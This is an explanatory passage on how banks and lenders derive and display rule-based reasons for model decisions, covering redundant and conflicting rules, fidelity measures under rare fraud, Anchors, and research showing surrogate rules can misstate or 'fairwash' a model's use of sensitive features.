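Shortness itself contributes to the conflicts. Two rules can apply to the same case unless their conditions on some feature are incompatible, such as when one requires a new device and the other a known device. The fewer conditions a rule has, the fewer cases it excludes, and the more likely it is to conflict with another rule.

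Some patterns also need many short rules because no single one can express them. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a boundary where one feature equals another. A bank might want to block any purchase larger than the customer's usual monthly spending. An ordinary decision tree can compare each feature only with fixed numbers, so it approximates the policy with a series of rules, such as blocking purchases over 100 when usual spending is under 100, and purchases over 200 when usual spending is under 200. A customer who reads one of these rules sees two thresholds and may never guess that the bank was comparing the purchase with their usual spending. Sheh and Monteath consider such a set of rules no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. That seems too strong for a customer reading one rule, but it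 is fair for anyone who has to understand the whole policy.

Other models add up the weights of all the rules that apply. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) applied one such method, RuleFit, to five datasets. The average number of rules that applied to a case ranged from 7 to 19 across the datasets, and the maximum was 35. In one model, two almost identical rules applied to the same 36 training cases and pushed the score in opposite directions. Any single rule a company displayed would be a small part of the sum.

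### Rewriting the tree

In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025), McTavish, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, propose a repair for single trees. They collect all the paths that lead to one outcome and simplify them with the Quine-McCluskey method, a 1950s technique for shortening logical formulas. The method merges conditions where it can, drops any rule that a shorter one makes unnecessary, and picks a smallest set of rules that still covers every case.

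In the bank's tree, the paths "over 500, new device" and "500 or less, new device" differ only in the amount, so they merge into "new device". The path for third payments loses "known device", because a new device would also lead to a block. The simplified policy blocks a payment if the device is new, or if the amount is 500 or less and this is the third payment in ten minutes.

The rewritten rules make the same decision as the tree in every case, and no rule contains a redundant condition. They can also decide some cases with missing data. If the bank doesn't know the amount yet, its original tree cannot get past the first test, but under the rewritten rules "new device" is still enough for a block. McTavish and colleagues tested this on a set of re-arrest records by deleting each item of data with probability one half. The rewritten rules could decide 2.4 times as many cases as the tree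 could when followed from the top.

Trees that make the same decisions also end up with the same rules. To see how often such duplicates occur, McTavish and colleagues listed every tree that scored close to the best possible and had at most three tests on any path. They removed trees whose last test leads to the same answer either way, then counted how many of the rest made different decisions from one another.

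| Data | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless last tests | Different decision policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Credit (FICO) | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 |

A lender would have, on average, seven credit trees to choose from for each policy. An applicant would get the same decision from all of them, but the reason given might depend on which tree the software happened to return.

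However, the minimal rules can leave out a sufficient reason. Suppose a bank blocks payments from new devices at night and payments from known devices abroad. These two rules cover every blocked payment, but neither shows that a payment made abroad at night is blocked whatever the device. A traveller who reads "new device, at night" may switch to her old phone and be blocked again. McTavish and colleagues offer a longer version, the Blake canonical form, that lists every minimal reason.

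That list can become very long. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) constructs a tree with seven features in which a single decision has eight minimal sufficient reasons. With 21 features, the same construction gives at least 1,024. No bank would show a customer all of those, so somebody has to choose which ones to show.

Simplifying a tree can also be slow. When McTavish and colleagues tried deeper trees, the simplification did not finish within 12 hours on two datasets, and they had to use a weaker version. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that the time and memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. They also object to the test for whether two trees decide alike, because a policy can have several equally short forms and the test is reliable only if the program always picks the same one. McTavish and colleagues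 state this as a requirement, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that common programming languages guarantee it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's own algorithms do the same tasks in polynomial time. A bank that only wants to trim the reason for one payment decision can use the fast methods from Izza and colleagues without rewriting the tree.

None of this yet helps a company that uses LightGBM or a random forest. McTavish and colleagues leave collections of trees to future work.

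### Whether a reader should care

A bank could reply that the path it displayed was true, since the payment was over 500, the device was new, and every payment like it gets blocked. Krishnamoorthy similarly says that overlapping rules are "not mathematical errors" but extra mental work for anyone tracing a prediction, and that only user studies can show how much that work matters. Izza and colleagues argue that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev expect people to relate better to two conditions than to five. Both claims are plausible, but neither group tested them on people.

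The logical standard can also be too strict, because a sufficient reason has to hold for every possible case, however unusual. If the bank always allows payments from a dozen cards that its engineers use for testing, every sufficient reason for a block has to include "not a test card", which no customer needs to know.

Still, the camera buyer's case was an ordinary one. She changed one of the stated conditions, expecting a different decision, and the decision stayed the same. A reviewer can make the same mistake. If he finds that a clerk typed 620 instead of 62, he may release the payment because one of the two stated conditions was false, although the tree would also block a payment of 62 from a new device. Redundant conditions are easy to remove, so a bank has little excuse for showing them.

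Missing conditions are worse than redundant ones. A rule with a redundant condition is still true in general, because everyone who meets it gets the same decision. But people who meet a rule from the middle of a list, or one that conflicts with another rule, may get different decisions, because the rule as stated leaves out a condition. A reviewer who learns from such rules will form wrong expectations about the next case and will be unable to explain why only one of two customers who meet the same rule is approved.

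Fraud blocking has a fairly simple solution to this problem. If every rule blocks payments and the system approves whatever no rule catches, the rules can't conflict and each is sufficient by itself. A program can remove the redundant conditions. Only approvals happen by default, and they rarely need explaining. Rudin's lender works the same way, with hundreds of rules that are each sufficient to refuse a loan, so the displayed rule is true however long the model is. This no longer works once the company adds rules that allow payments, as Stripe lets its merchants do. Even without such rules, several blocking rules can apply at once, and a customer who sees only one may fix that problem and then be blocked by another.

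## When the rule imitates another model: extraction methods and fidelity scores

A company that uses LightGBM or a random forest for its decisions has no short rule to show, so it has to extract one from the model. *Rules Extraction* (2020), a Chaire Lusis project at the French engineering school CentraleSupélec, started from bank operators who liked rules because they were readable but also wanted the better detection of machine learning. To extract rules, a company can either fit one rule set to all of the model's outputs or search for a separate rule each time somebody asks about a payment.

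### One rule set for the whole model

Fitting a rule set to a model is ordinary rule learning, except that the learner predicts which payments the model blocks instead of which are fraudulent. Missing and late labels are no longer a problem, because the model can label every payment immediately. If the company needs more examples than its past payments provide, it can generate artificial payments and run the model on them.

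When the model is a collection of trees, every path is already a rule, so a program only has to choose among them. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) reviews several ways of choosing. One of them, SIRUS, limits the forest's cut-offs to quantiles, so that the same rules recur in many trees, and keeps the rules that appear most often. Bonasera and Carrizosa's own method picks rules so that each training case falls under exactly one. The chosen rules therefore can't conflict on a training case, though they might on a future one.

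Bonasera and Carrizosa also complain that earlier work on tree ensembles compares extraction methods by how well the rules predict the true outcome and neglects how well they match the model. Accuracy is the wrong measure for a displayed rule, because catching frauds that the model missed would raise a rule set's accuracy but make it a worse account of the model.

### Fidelity when blocks are rare

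The usual measure of the match is fidelity. Write f for the underlying model, g for the surrogate rule and x₁ to xₙ for the cases. Then

fidelity = (number of cases i for which g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

Suppose a model handles 100,000 payments and blocks 300 of them. The surrogate rule "new device and amount over 500" applies to 260 payments, and the model blocks 180 of those.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
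|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Rule does not apply | 120 | 99,620 | 99,740 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Of 100,000 payments, the rule and the model agree on 180 that both would block and 99,620 that both would allow, so the fidelity is 99.8 percent. Yet the rule would block only 60 percent of the payments the model blocks, and the model agrees with only 69 percent of the rule's blocks. Nearly all the agreement comes from ordinary payments that neither would stop. A rule that never blocks anything would agree with the model on 99,700 payments, for a fidelity of 99.7 percent.

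Counting disagreements gives a much less impressive result than 99.8 percent agreement. The rule that never blocks disagrees with the model 300 times. The rule "new device and amount over 500" disagrees 200 times, because it misses 120 payments the model blocks and blocks 80 the model allows. It therefore removes a third of the disagreement.

Fidelity can also rank rules badly. Suppose "new device" alone applies to 900 payments, including all 300 that the model blocked. It differs from the model on 600 payments, so its fidelity is 99.4 percent, which is lower than the fidelity of never blocking. But it is the only one of the three rules that applies to every blocked payment.

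A blocked customer is one of the 300 in the first column, and the company has no rule to show for 120 of them. A reviewer who remembers the rule and applies it to later files depends on the first row, where 80 of the 260 payments that matched the rule went through. The 99,620 payments that didn't match the rule and went through are of no use to either person. If the company displays the rule only on blocked payments that match it, the rule and the model will agree on every displayed case whatever the rule is, even if it is "amount over 0".

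Precision and the share of blocks covered don't have this problem, but at least one other alternative to fidelity does. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, observe that a rule usually describes cases that get a certain prediction, but cases outside the rule may get it too. They want a rule to be necessary as well as sufficient, so their measure multiplies the share of matching cases that get the output by the share of non-matching cases that don't. For the rule in the table, that is 180/260 times 99,620/99,740, or about 0.69. The second factor is 0.999, so the 120 missed blocks barely lower the score. A rule that matched only one blocked payment would score 0.997. The measure makes more sense where both outcomes are common.

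All these numbers measure only how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, which Bonasera and Carrizosa call external fidelity. Internal fidelity, meaning that the surrogate also reaches its outputs the way the model does, is much harder to measure.

### Anchors: a rule for one payment

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) objects to imitating a whole model with a simple one, because the simple model can't reproduce the complex one everywhere and its readers can't tell where it fails. The paper's method, also called Anchors, looks for a rule around a single case. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case, under which the model's output almost always stays the same when the other features change. This is a sufficient reason with "always" relaxed to "nearly always". The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

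Write x for the case, A for a candidate rule and z for an altered version of the case. The method uses two quantities:

precision(A) = share of altered cases meeting A for which f(z) = f(x)

coverage(A) = share of all sampled cases that meet A

The search tries to find the rule with the largest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. For the camera buyer, it might run as follows, with invented percentages.

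1. The program lists conditions that are true of her payment. It first divides amounts and other numbers into ranges, usually by quantiles.
2. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every payment, and tries adding each condition in turn. To test "new device", it draws complete rows from a file of past payments, changes the device in each to a new one, and leaves the rest of the row alone. Then it runs the model on these altered payments. Suppose the model blocks 12 percent of them.
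3. "Amount over 500" gets 4 percent, and the other conditions get their own figures. To save time, the program doesn't test all of them equally. It keeps sampling for the current leader and its closest rival until it can separate them.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates, adds a second condition to each, and tests again. "New device and amount over 500" reaches 70 percent.
5. A third condition, "delivery address far from home", brings the figure to 96 percent. Once the program has sampled enough to be confident that the precision exceeds 95 percent, it has an anchor.
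6. It goes on looking for an anchor with larger coverage. It can drop any candidate that already covers less than the best anchor so far, because an added condition never increases coverage.

In this example, the rule on the customer's screen did not meet the threshold. A bank that insisted on a rule with two conditions would have to lower the threshold to 70 percent, and the model would then allow three in ten of the altered payments that match the displayed rule.

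The precision is measured on altered payments, which can differ from real ones. For example, the program may mark a device as new in a row that records forty earlier orders from it. Ribeiro and colleagues list making realistic alterations among the unsolved problems.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for three kinds of model on three datasets, which covered incomes, re-arrests of released prisoners, and loans from the website Lending Club. On real held-out cases, the anchors were roughly as precise as intended, with average precision between 93.4 and 99.7 percent. Average coverage, the share of cases to which an anchor applies, ranged from 28.6 percent for a logistic regression on loans to 1.1 percent for a neural network on re-arrests.

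They also tested whether 26 students with some training in machine learning could use such rules to predict a model's output. The students saw ten of the model's predictions, and later one or two explanations, and guessed its output for new cases. They could also answer "I don't know." On the income data, the students' guesses were right 55 percent of the time without an explanation and every time after one anchor, but the share of cases in which they guessed fell from 80 to 43 percent. With a second anchor, they guessed more often and were right 87 percent of the time.

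On the re-arrest data, students who saw one anchor and students who saw one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that gives each feature a weight, both predicted the model's output correctly about 98 percent of the time. The anchor group was faster and answered less often. The best result for rules is that students could tell when a rule didn't apply. However, they only had to predict the model's output, while a fraud reviewer has to judge whether that output is right.

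Anchors can also help auditors of the model. One anchor for a prediction of re-arrest was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it to decide bail.

### Why rare fraud upsets the sampling

Those example models came from balanced versions of the datasets. In payment data, nearly every row the program draws is an ordinary purchase, which causes problems in both directions.

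To explain a block by the model that blocks 0.3 percent of payments, the search starts from an empty rule with a precision of about 0.3 percent and has to find conditions that raise it more than 300-fold. Seldon, which develops the software library Alibi, warns that when the search explains a case from the minority class, it samples too many values typical of the majority and produces long anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that very rare classes can need complex anchors with low coverage.

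When the search is used to explain an allowed payment, it returns the empty rule, because the model allows 99.7 percent of altered payments whatever their features, which already passes the 95 percent threshold. According to Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation for that library's version of the method, empty anchors can be typical of very imbalanced data. An investigator who wants to know why the model allowed a fraudulent payment would get a rule with no conditions.

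The search also becomes less reliable, because in its first rounds it has to choose between conditions that all have low precision. With the settings Ribeiro and colleagues used, it may treat two candidates as equally good if their precision is within ten percentage points. A condition that raises the block rate twentyfold, from 0.3 to 6 percent, can therefore be dropped in favor of one that has no effect. Keeping ten candidates in each round makes this less likely, but a fraud model can easily have a hundred features. By default, Alibi runs the model on batches of 100 altered payments. For a condition that leaves the block rate at 0.3 percent, about three in four batches would contain no blocked payments.

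Narrow rules are hard to compare on coverage as well. Alibi estimates coverage from 10,000 samples by default. A rule that applies to 260 payments in 100,000 should match about 26 of those samples, give or take five. One that applies to 20 in 100,000 should match about two, and about one time in seven it will match none. Which anchor is selected as the broadest then depends partly on chance, and a second run may give the same customer a different reason.

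An obvious remedy is to sample from a file in which half the payments are blocked ones. The search then works better, but its percentages no longer describe the bank's traffic. If 95 percent of the payments a rule matches in such a file of recorded payments are blocked ones, the rule matches blocked payments at 19 times the rate of allowed ones. Real traffic has 3 blocked payments for every 997 allowed, so the rule would match blocked and allowed payments there in the ratio 57 to 997, and only about 5 percent of its matches would be blocked payments.

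Cases near a threshold are difficult even in balanced data. For one person to whom the income model gave a probability of 0.57, just above the threshold, the anchor had nine conditions, including age range, race, marital status and occupation. Almost any change to this person's data would have changed the prediction. In fraud blocking, some scores in the review band lie close to a threshold, so anchors may be longest for many of the payments that a reviewer has to decide on.

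### Anchors that contradict each other

Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unlikely that two anchors with different outputs would apply to the same case, partly because each has such high precision. To check this, Siala and colleagues repeated the original set-up with the same three datasets and four kinds of model, generated an anchor for every case in the validation data, and used their solver to find pairs that could both apply to the same case. The table gives the percentage of conflicting pairs among all pairs of anchors with different outputs.

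| Model | Re-arrest | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |

Every combination had conflicts. The lowest figure, 0.25 percent, represented 65 conflicting pairs among 321 rules, and the neural network on the income data had 3,212 conflicting pairs among 597 rules. As with the Orange rule sets, the solver counts every possible overlap, whether or not any real person falls into it.

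The loan data don't fit well with Siala and colleagues' suggestion that more accurate models have fewer conflicts. Logistic regression was almost as accurate as the random forest (83.5 against 83.6 percent) but had eight times the rate of conflicts, and the least accurate model, the neural network, had the lowest rate. The breadth of the rules may be a better explanation, since broad rules have more chances to overlap. Logistic regression had the anchors with the largest coverage on all three datasets in the original tests by Ribeiro and colleagues.

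When two conflicting anchors apply to one payment, at least one of them must be wrong about it, which a precision of 95 percent allows. The company may never notice, because it computes a new rule for each file and each rule fits its own file. The reviewer is more likely to notice. If he has learned from earlier files that the model allows daytime payments by regular customers, and it then blocks such a payment for "new device and amount over 500", he has two rules from the same system that support opposite decisions.

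### Rules that no recorded case contradicts

*Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) removes this leeway for past cases. Its method also gives each case its own rule, but it accepts a rule only if the model gave the same output for every past case that meets the conditions. It does not generate altered payments.

The method finds a short rule of this kind by solving a set cover problem. For a blocked payment, it looks for the fewest conditions that are true of that payment and together exclude every allowed payment on record. Suppose the bank's records held only three allowed payments: 700 from a known device, 80 from a new device, and 900 from a known device. "New device" and "amount over 500" are both true of the camera buyer's payment. The first excludes the payments of 700 and 900, and the second excludes the payment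 of 80. Neither condition excludes all three, so the shortest rule that these two conditions allow is "new device and amount over 500".

With more data, the bank could tell her, for example, that "all 60 past payments over 500 from a new device were blocked". Anyone with access to the records can check that statement. But it would be true even if neither the device nor the amount influenced the score, so it is better called a summary than a reason. Two such rules with different outputs cannot both apply to a recorded payment, because the model would have had to both block and allow it.

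None of this guarantees that the model will follow the rule on a 61st payment. If the 60 payments were a random sample and the bank had fixed the rule before looking at them, a standard approximation would put the rate of exceptions below 3/60, or 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the program chose the rule because it had no exceptions among those payments, so the true rate could well be higher. Two consistent rules can also conflict on a future payment, as anchors can.

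Rudin and Shaposhnik tried the method on credit-risk models built from FICO challenge data, and it produced short rules within seconds. About half the applicants in those data count as bad risks. Fraud is harder for the method because the rules must exclude so many allowed payments. In the earlier example of 100,000 payments, "new device and amount over 500" matches 80 payments that the model allowed, so the rule fails the test and needs more conditions. Each extra year of records strengthens the guarantee but tends to lengthen the rules. A bank could keep the rules short by checking them only against last month's payments, but then it should say so on the screen.

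### A network that learns rules beside its own score

The methods described so far look for rules in a model that has already been trained. Alexander (2026), in *How a Neural Network Learned Its Own Fraud Rules*, trained the model and the rules together, on the same public card-payment dataset that Lumadjeng and colleagues used. The code page, *neuro-symbolic-ai-fraud-pytorch*, gives the details.

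Each payment goes down two paths. One is an ordinary neural network with three layers. The other has three adjustable cut-offs for each feature and combines the resulting conditions into up to four rules. The cut-offs start out soft, so that a payment near one partly meets the condition, and they harden towards yes or no as training goes on. The final score is a weighted average,

score = α × network + (1 − α) × rules

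and training sets α as well. It settled at about 0.88 on average. The training objective also includes a term for consistency between the two paths and a penalty that pushes the rules towards fewer conditions. Afterwards the program prints the rules, leaving out any condition whose weight is below 0.5. One of the five runs produced a rule with five conditions on the dataset's numbered features.

The rule predicts fraud when V14 is more than 1.5 standard deviations below average, V12 is more than 0.9 below, V10 is more than 0.8 below, and V4 and V11 are each more than 0.5 above.

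Alexander did measure agreement between the rules and the network, and fidelity averaged 0.993 against a target of 0.85. But only 0.17 percent of these payments are frauds. If fidelity is simple agreement over all test payments, and the network flags about as many payments as there are frauds, a rule that never flags anything would score about 0.998, so the 0.85 target would be far too easy. A fidelity of 0.993 would then mean roughly 300 disagreements in a test set with just over 70 frauds.

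The rules caught 81 percent of the frauds on average, so they found a real pattern. Neither number shows how often the network agreed with a rule when it applied, which a reviewer reading the rule would need to know.

The rules contribute to the score, so they aren't pure surrogates, but with α at 0.88 they contribute little. If the bank blocked payments that scored 0.5 or more, the rules could change the outcome only when the network's output was between about 0.43 and 0.57. The combined system was also slightly worse at finding fraud than the network alone (area under the precision-recall curve of 0.721 versus 0.770), though the results varied a lot between runs.

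Agreement between the rule and the model can also fade after launch. daily.dev's *Neuro-Symbolic Fraud Detection* summarises a follow-up experiment in which the relation between features and fraud gradually changed. The network path compensated but the rule path could not, so the mismatch served as an early warning for engineers. A reviewer still relying on last year's rule, however, would be reading about a pattern that the score no longer followed as closely.

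*Neural Rule Lists* presents NeuRules, a method that also learns cut-offs and conditions by the gradient methods used for neural networks. But training produces a strict rule list that makes the predictions itself, so there is no other model for the rules to agree with.

A customer could not understand the printed rule, because V14 is one of the dataset's anonymised mixtures and the publisher has not disclosed what went into it. She can't check whether the value is right or tell whether using her old phone would raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. The reviewer can't either, so if she called to explain the new phone, he couldn't compare her explanation with the rule.

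A bank that trained the same system on its own data could use named features, which would at least make the rule readable. If it used mixtures of features, it would know the formula for each one, but the formula for V14 might involve dozens of features, and very different payments can produce the same value. Alexander's measure of simplicity doesn't reflect any of this because it counts features per rule. The rule containing V14 has five, which meets the target of fewer than eight.

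## How a rule can match the decisions and give the wrong reasons

A surrogate rule can match every decision a model makes (perfect fidelity) and still give the wrong reasons for those decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove this with a small example in *How do I fool you?*

### Two features that always agree

The example has two features, x₁ and x₂. The values of x₁ come from a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model B tests only the second feature, and the rule E tests only the first:

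B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every case, x₁ is at least zero exactly when x₂ is. The rule therefore always agrees with the model, and its fidelity is 100 percent, even though the model doesn't use x₁. If x₂ were race and x₁ were something unobjectionable, the rule would hide the model's use of race and still have perfect fidelity.

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the link does not hold, and the rule predicts 1 while the model gives 0. The rule still had a perfect score because the data contained no cases like this one.

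The same thing could happen with payments. Suppose customers always pay with a stored card on a known device and always type in the card number on a new one. A model that blocks typed card numbers then makes the same decision as the rule "block payments from new devices" on every payment in the bank's records. The camera buyer reads that her new phone caused the block and goes back to her old one. The card stored there has expired, so she types in the number of its replacement. The rule predicts that the payment will go through, but the model blocks it again.

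Such cases may be rare in past data, but displaying the rule makes them more common. A customer who reads a reason changes only the feature it names, so features that used to occur together no longer do. Agreement on past payments is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when customers act on the rule.

Two different models can agree on every case in a bank's records. Rudin argues that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, because it would then be identical to the model and nobody would need the model. That is true if fidelity covers every possible case, but not if it covers only the recorded ones.

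Features are seldom exactly equal in real data, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a result that doesn't require them to be. Suppose the best rule set, with or without race, disagrees with the model on 1 percent of cases. Suppose also that a complex model without race could match the original on all but 1 percent, because other features nearly reveal race. Finally, suppose that leaving race out of a rule set that imitates this second model adds half a percentage point of disagreement. Some rule set without race then disagrees with the original model on at most 1 + 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 percent of cases, which meets a 95 percent fidelity requirement.

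### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such rules change people's opinion of a model. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail, with 37 features each, and asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict who would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out, while earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court topped the list to include.

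The researchers built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features about the defendant's record. The model was itself a set of readable rules, so they could show it to some of the students, and they also built three rule sets that imitated it. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the imitations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

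| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two record features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two record features only | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. In their written reasons, students mostly cited whether race and gender appeared in the rules. In the two groups whose rules left out both features, most students trusted the model despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. Fidelity didn't help them either, because the rule sets that led 10 and 88 percent of students to trust the model differed in fidelity by less than one percentage point.

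The 41 students were split into four groups of only about ten. If seven out of ten say yes, the true rate could plausibly be from 35 to 93 percent, and one or two answers could account for the gap between 70 and 88 percent. The gap between 10 percent and 70 percent or more is harder to attribute to chance. However, the participants were students rather than judges, and they assessed a whole rule set rather than a reason for one case.

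The other six students tried a possible remedy, an interactive tool that let them explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate a rate, but it makes sense that the tool would help, because the user rather than the company chooses which features the rules mention. The user still has to suspect the right feature. In the example of the typed card numbers, even a reviewer who asked about typed numbers on known devices would find no such payments in the bank's records.

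### The COMPAS dispute

The law students saw rules that left out race although the model used it. The dispute over COMPAS, the commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, was about the opposite error, in which a rule includes race although the model doesn't use it. In Rudin's account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Criminologists replied that the fitted model did not show what COMPAS used. Rudin agrees, and adds that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

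A linear model can give the wrong reasons for a tool's scores when the tool is nonlinear. Suppose a tool uses only age, giving 10 points to people aged 20 and 4 points to people aged 30 or 40. Half of group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. Both groups have an average age of 30, but group A averages 7 points and group B averages 4. A linear model that uses age and group can't represent points that drop between 20 and 30 and then level off. Instead, it gives group A an extra 3 points for group membership, although the tool has no information about groups.

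ProPublica still had a reasonable case. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders had to work from its outputs, and a difference in scores between races is worth reporting whichever features produce it. A defendant who stays in jail because of a high score is no better off if the difference came through age and criminal history. The critics also didn't show that COMPAS ignored race, and Rudin says only that this is "entirely possible".

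Whether a tool uses race directly or produces a racial difference through criminal history matters most for choosing a remedy, because the tool's owner can remove race only if it is a feature. Rudin suggests calling fitted models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. ProPublica's finding would then be a claim about who gets high COMPAS scores, which the outputs can support, rather than about how COMPAS calculates them.

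### Whether surrogate rules use the model's features

COMPAS is only one tool, and Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their rules to mislead, so neither example shows how often ordinary surrogate rules rely on the wrong features. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) tested this on 30 public datasets in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*. They trained random forests, XGBoost models and support vector machines, then fitted rules to each model's outputs. On test data the rules matched the models well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82 or 0.83. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

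They then compared the features in each rule with the same number of the model's most important features, using

overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

If a rule tests the device and the amount, and the model's top two features are the amount and the number of recent attempts, they share one of three features, an overlap of one third. The average overlap was 0.18 for random forests, 0.24 for XGBoost and 0.25 for support vector machines. For random forests and support vector machines, the median was zero, so at least half the rules shared no feature with the model's top few.

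To find the important features, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the model performed. Shuffling a feature breaks its links with the other features. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, shuffling x₁ would change none of the model's outputs and shuffling x₂ would change about half of them, so this test identifies the feature the model uses, which can't be identified from fidelity.

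The proposed remedy is to give the rule learner this ranking of features by importance. The learner starts with conditions on the most important feature and adds the others in order. With a single ranking for all cases, the average overlap rose to between 0.68 and 0.74. Another version ranked the features separately for each case using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. Its overlap reached 0.69 for random forests and 0.76 for XGBoost. Fidelity, or agreement with the model, fell slightly with the separate rankings and clearly with the single ranking. A company that selects rules by fidelity alone would therefore tend to reject the version that uses the right features.

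Kozielski and colleagues also tested Anchors, the method that searches for a rule around a single case, on 21 of the datasets. Its average overlap was between 0.34 and 0.52, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for their own rules.

The improvement is partly built in, because the researchers scored the rules against the same ranking they had given the learner. The ranking can also be wrong, particularly for single cases, where SHAP is an approximation. Two rules can also use the right feature with different cut-offs. The low overlap of the ordinary rules is the stronger finding, because the way they were built neither favoured nor penalised the model's main features.

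### Several rules for one model

One of the study's examples is a loan applicant whom the XGBoost model classified as a bad risk, mainly because of the loan's duration and amount. Three methods each produced a rule for this decision:

- Kozielski and colleagues' method gave a duration of at least 44 and an amount between 6,544 and 7,118.
- Anchors gave ten conditions, including savings, housing, age and "sex = male".
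- A standard rule learner gave a duration of at least 44, a skilled job and an age of at least 7.

All three had a precision of 100 percent in the study's data. The applicant could learn that the problem was the size of the loan, his skilled job or almost everything about him, and none of these answers would conflict with the records. (Every borrower presumably meets the condition on age in the third rule, so it is also redundant.)

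Different rules can fit the decisions almost equally well whenever features carry similar information. In payment fraud, a new device often comes with a new delivery address, a typed card number and an unfamiliar internet connection. Several pairs of these features can pick out nearly the same payments, and small chance differences in the data determine which pair fits best.

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, measured how much those accidents matter. They trained a model on each of nine datasets, including film viewing, supermarket purchases and Facebook likes. They then drew ten random samples from the training data, with repeats allowed, and fitted a small decision tree to the model's outputs on each sample. Although the model stayed the same, pairs of trees shared on average only 6 to 38 percent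 of their features, depending on the dataset, by the overlap measure that Kozielski and colleagues used. On the Facebook data, where the model predicted gender, fidelity was 75 percent and the overlap was 12 percent. Two trees with ten features each would have about that overlap if they shared two features.

These datasets have between 1,682 and about 191,000 features, many of which are close substitutes. A fraud model with a hundred features would probably give more stable rules. But if a bank refits its surrogate every month, the reasons given for similar blocks could still change while the model stays the same, and reviewers might think that the pattern of fraud had changed.

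Ramon and colleagues grouped related features, such as Facebook pages on the same subject. This raised fidelity by six percentage points on average, but improved stability on only five of the nine datasets. The rules were most stable where a few broad groups were enough. With ten groups, the overlap reached 75 percent on one film dataset and 77 percent on the supermarket data. A bank could similarly combine new devices, new addresses and typed card numbers into "unfamiliar circumstances". That reason might stay the same after a refit, but a reviewer would no longer know which fact to check.

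### Choosing the most flattering rule

If many rules fit about equally well, somebody has to choose one, and the company that made the decision usually does. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. To show how easy it is, they wrote a program called LaundryML. It adapts CORELS, the algorithm that finds the best rule list for a given penalty on length, and minimises

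(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

Disagreement is one minus fidelity. Unfairness is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the rule list gives the favourable outcome. λK is the penalty on length, and β sets the weight given to fairness. The program returns 50 rule lists, so the company can choose among them.

The researchers kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model and chose the one with the highest fidelity. On American census data, a random forest that predicted high incomes had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen list agreed with the forest in 90.8 percent of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points. On re-arrest records, the gap fell from 17 to 8 points, but fidelity was only 74.8 percent, which might make an auditor suspicious.

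Explaining one decision at a time is easier, because the rule list has to match the model only for that person. The researchers took 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had rejected and looked for a rule list for each. The list had to give the woman the same outcome and treat men and women among people similar to her as equally as possible. With β at 0.9, they found a list for every woman with no gap between men and women in that group. A displayed rule also explains one decision, so this is the more worrying result for banks and their customers.

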